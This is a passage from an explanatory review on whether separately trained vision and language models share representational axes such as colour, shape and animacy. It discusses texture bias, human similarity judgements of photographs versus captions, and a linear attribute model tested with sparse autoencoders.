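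These results all concern directions within single vision-language models. The directions come from pictures, at a point where training has already adapted the vision encoder's output for the language model. The steering shows that the language model can use them, as the training intended. To connect these results with claim 3, a researcher would have to compare a colour direction computed from words in a text-only model with one carried over from a vision model never trained with text. The similarity between the three models isn't evidence for claim 3 either, because all three learned from images and text together.

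### Shape in text and texture in images

Evidence about shape in text models is scarce, so there is little to compare with image models. In Kamitani's table, captions contained almost no information about curved and straight edges, but that measure covers the whole photograph, including the background, and people don't usually mention edges in captions. A text model could still encode that oranges are round. Blind and sighted people agree about animals' shapes, which gives some reason to expect this, but no study seems to have tested a shape direction in a text-only model on new objects and then transferred it to or from an image model.

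Mahner and colleagues cite earlier findings that vision models rely more on texture, relative to shape, than people do. Researchers usually test this with pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. A model that relies on texture will label this an elephant. Models vary in how strongly they rely on texture, so it is worth running such a test on the image model being compared.

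In ordinary photographs, many round things are smooth fruit or balls and many long things are wooden or metal tools, so a shape direction fitted to them that seems to represent roundness could mostly represent smoothness. Kamitani's results give some support to this worry. With DreamSim as the third space, the brain and the vision models agreed better on texture energy (0.40, where lower is better) than on curved edges (0.58). Pictures that pair each outline with several textures would separate shape from texture in the image model.

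### Agreement with human judgements

People can also judge how similar pictures are to each other and how similar descriptions are to each other, which gives an idea of how much agreement to expect. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, asked 63 participants to arrange 100 scene photographs on a screen so that similar ones were close together. In a separate session, the participants did the same with captions of the photographs.

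Averaged over all participants, the distances between photographs and the distances between captions had a correlation of 0.78. Between individuals, the correlation was only 0.16. Averaging removes personal differences and noise, so the higher figure describes what people have in common, not how one person judges. If each average combines 63 equally noisy arrangements, the two figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.19 between two people who both arrange photographs or both arrange captions. Changing from pictures to captions would then reduce agreement much less than changing from one person to another.

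Participants' memory of the other version doesn't explain the match, because the match was also present in the first sessions. Broad categories might explain much of it. The scenes included people, animals, interiors and landscapes, and two arrangements that separated only these groups would already correlate substantially. The researchers didn't test animacy separately, so it's unclear how much each category contributes.

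They also compared people's arrangements with two kinds of image network that had the same architecture and training pictures. One learned to predict category labels, and the other a language model's vectors for the captions. The second matched human judgements better, for both captions and photographs. This suggests that the language model's vectors contain more of the information people use to judge similarity than category labels do. The result isn't evidence about separately trained models, because the second network was trained to predict the language model's vectors.

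Mahner and colleagues found a related pattern without using text: vision models with more widely shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgements better. Those dimensions mostly reflect categories, so the result is consistent with Koepke and colleagues' finding that image and text models agree mainly at a coarse level. However, agreement with people does not replace a direct test of animacy.

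### Attributes as the source of agreement

Why would separately trained models share any axes at all? Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that models agree because objects have the same attributes whichever modality they appear in, and because models encode those attributes as directions. They write a model's vector for an object X as

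f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η.

Here Z is a list of ones and zeros recording which attributes the object has, and is the same for every model. M lists the weights a particular model gives the attributes, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of A are the model's directions for the attributes, and η is noise. If the directions are nearly at right angles and the noise is small, the dot product of two objects is approximately the sum of M₁M₂ over the attributes they share. Objects that share many attributes are then neighbours in every model.

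The weights can still change the neighbours. Take the cooked lobster from the earlier example and suppose it has three attributes: animal, red and food. The tomato is red and food, the fire engine is red and a vehicle, and the cat is just an animal. An image model might give red a weight of 2 and everything else a weight of 1, while a text model gives animal a weight of 2, red a weight of 0.5 and everything else a weight of 1. With directions at right angles and no noise, the lobster's cosines are:

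| Compared with | Image model | Text model |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Fire engine | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Cat | 0.41 | 0.87 |

The lobster's two nearest neighbours are the tomato and fire engine in the image model, but the cat and tomato in the text model, as in the earlier example. The two models have all the same attributes, yet only one of the two neighbours matches. Different weights are therefore another possible reason for a modest mutual score between models that share their axes.

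To test the account, Bangachev and colleagues collected 30 sets of vectors for COCO pictures and captions from image models, text models and jointly trained ones. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each set, then compared the mutual scores of the original vectors and the sparse features, with k = 10 and samples of 1,000 items. The sparse features usually agreed better, especially across modalities. The researchers also matched features between models, and the real match was thousands of standard deviations above shuffled pairings.

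That gap is too large to be due to chance, but a full shuffle can't show whether the models share detailed attributes or just broad categories. Sparse features might also agree better simply because discarding weak features removes small differences between models, as averaging captions does. This could raise the score even if the features don't correspond to attributes such as "red" or "alive". The researchers name other problems with sparse autoencoders, including features that mix several meanings.

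Text models agreed better about common words than about rare ones, and the loss of agreement was roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency. This fits the noise term, because sampling error would follow the same pattern if frequent words gave a model more examples to learn from. The trend remained when the researchers compared only words of the same grammatical type, or only words that are a single token in every model. Animals and objects are therefore worth matching on word frequency, since otherwise one side of an animacy axis could have noisier vectors than the other.

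The experiments didn't label any features, so they don't show that animacy, shape or colour are among the shared ones. They probably couldn't have shown this for animacy. The researchers removed every feature that was active for more than 10% of the items, because such features are unlikely to have a single meaning. About half of COCO's photographs contain a person, so a general feature for living things would have far exceeded the limit. Narrower features, such as one for dogs or one for birds, could have stayed in, but two models that agreed on all of these would not necessarily share a single direction that separates living things from objects.
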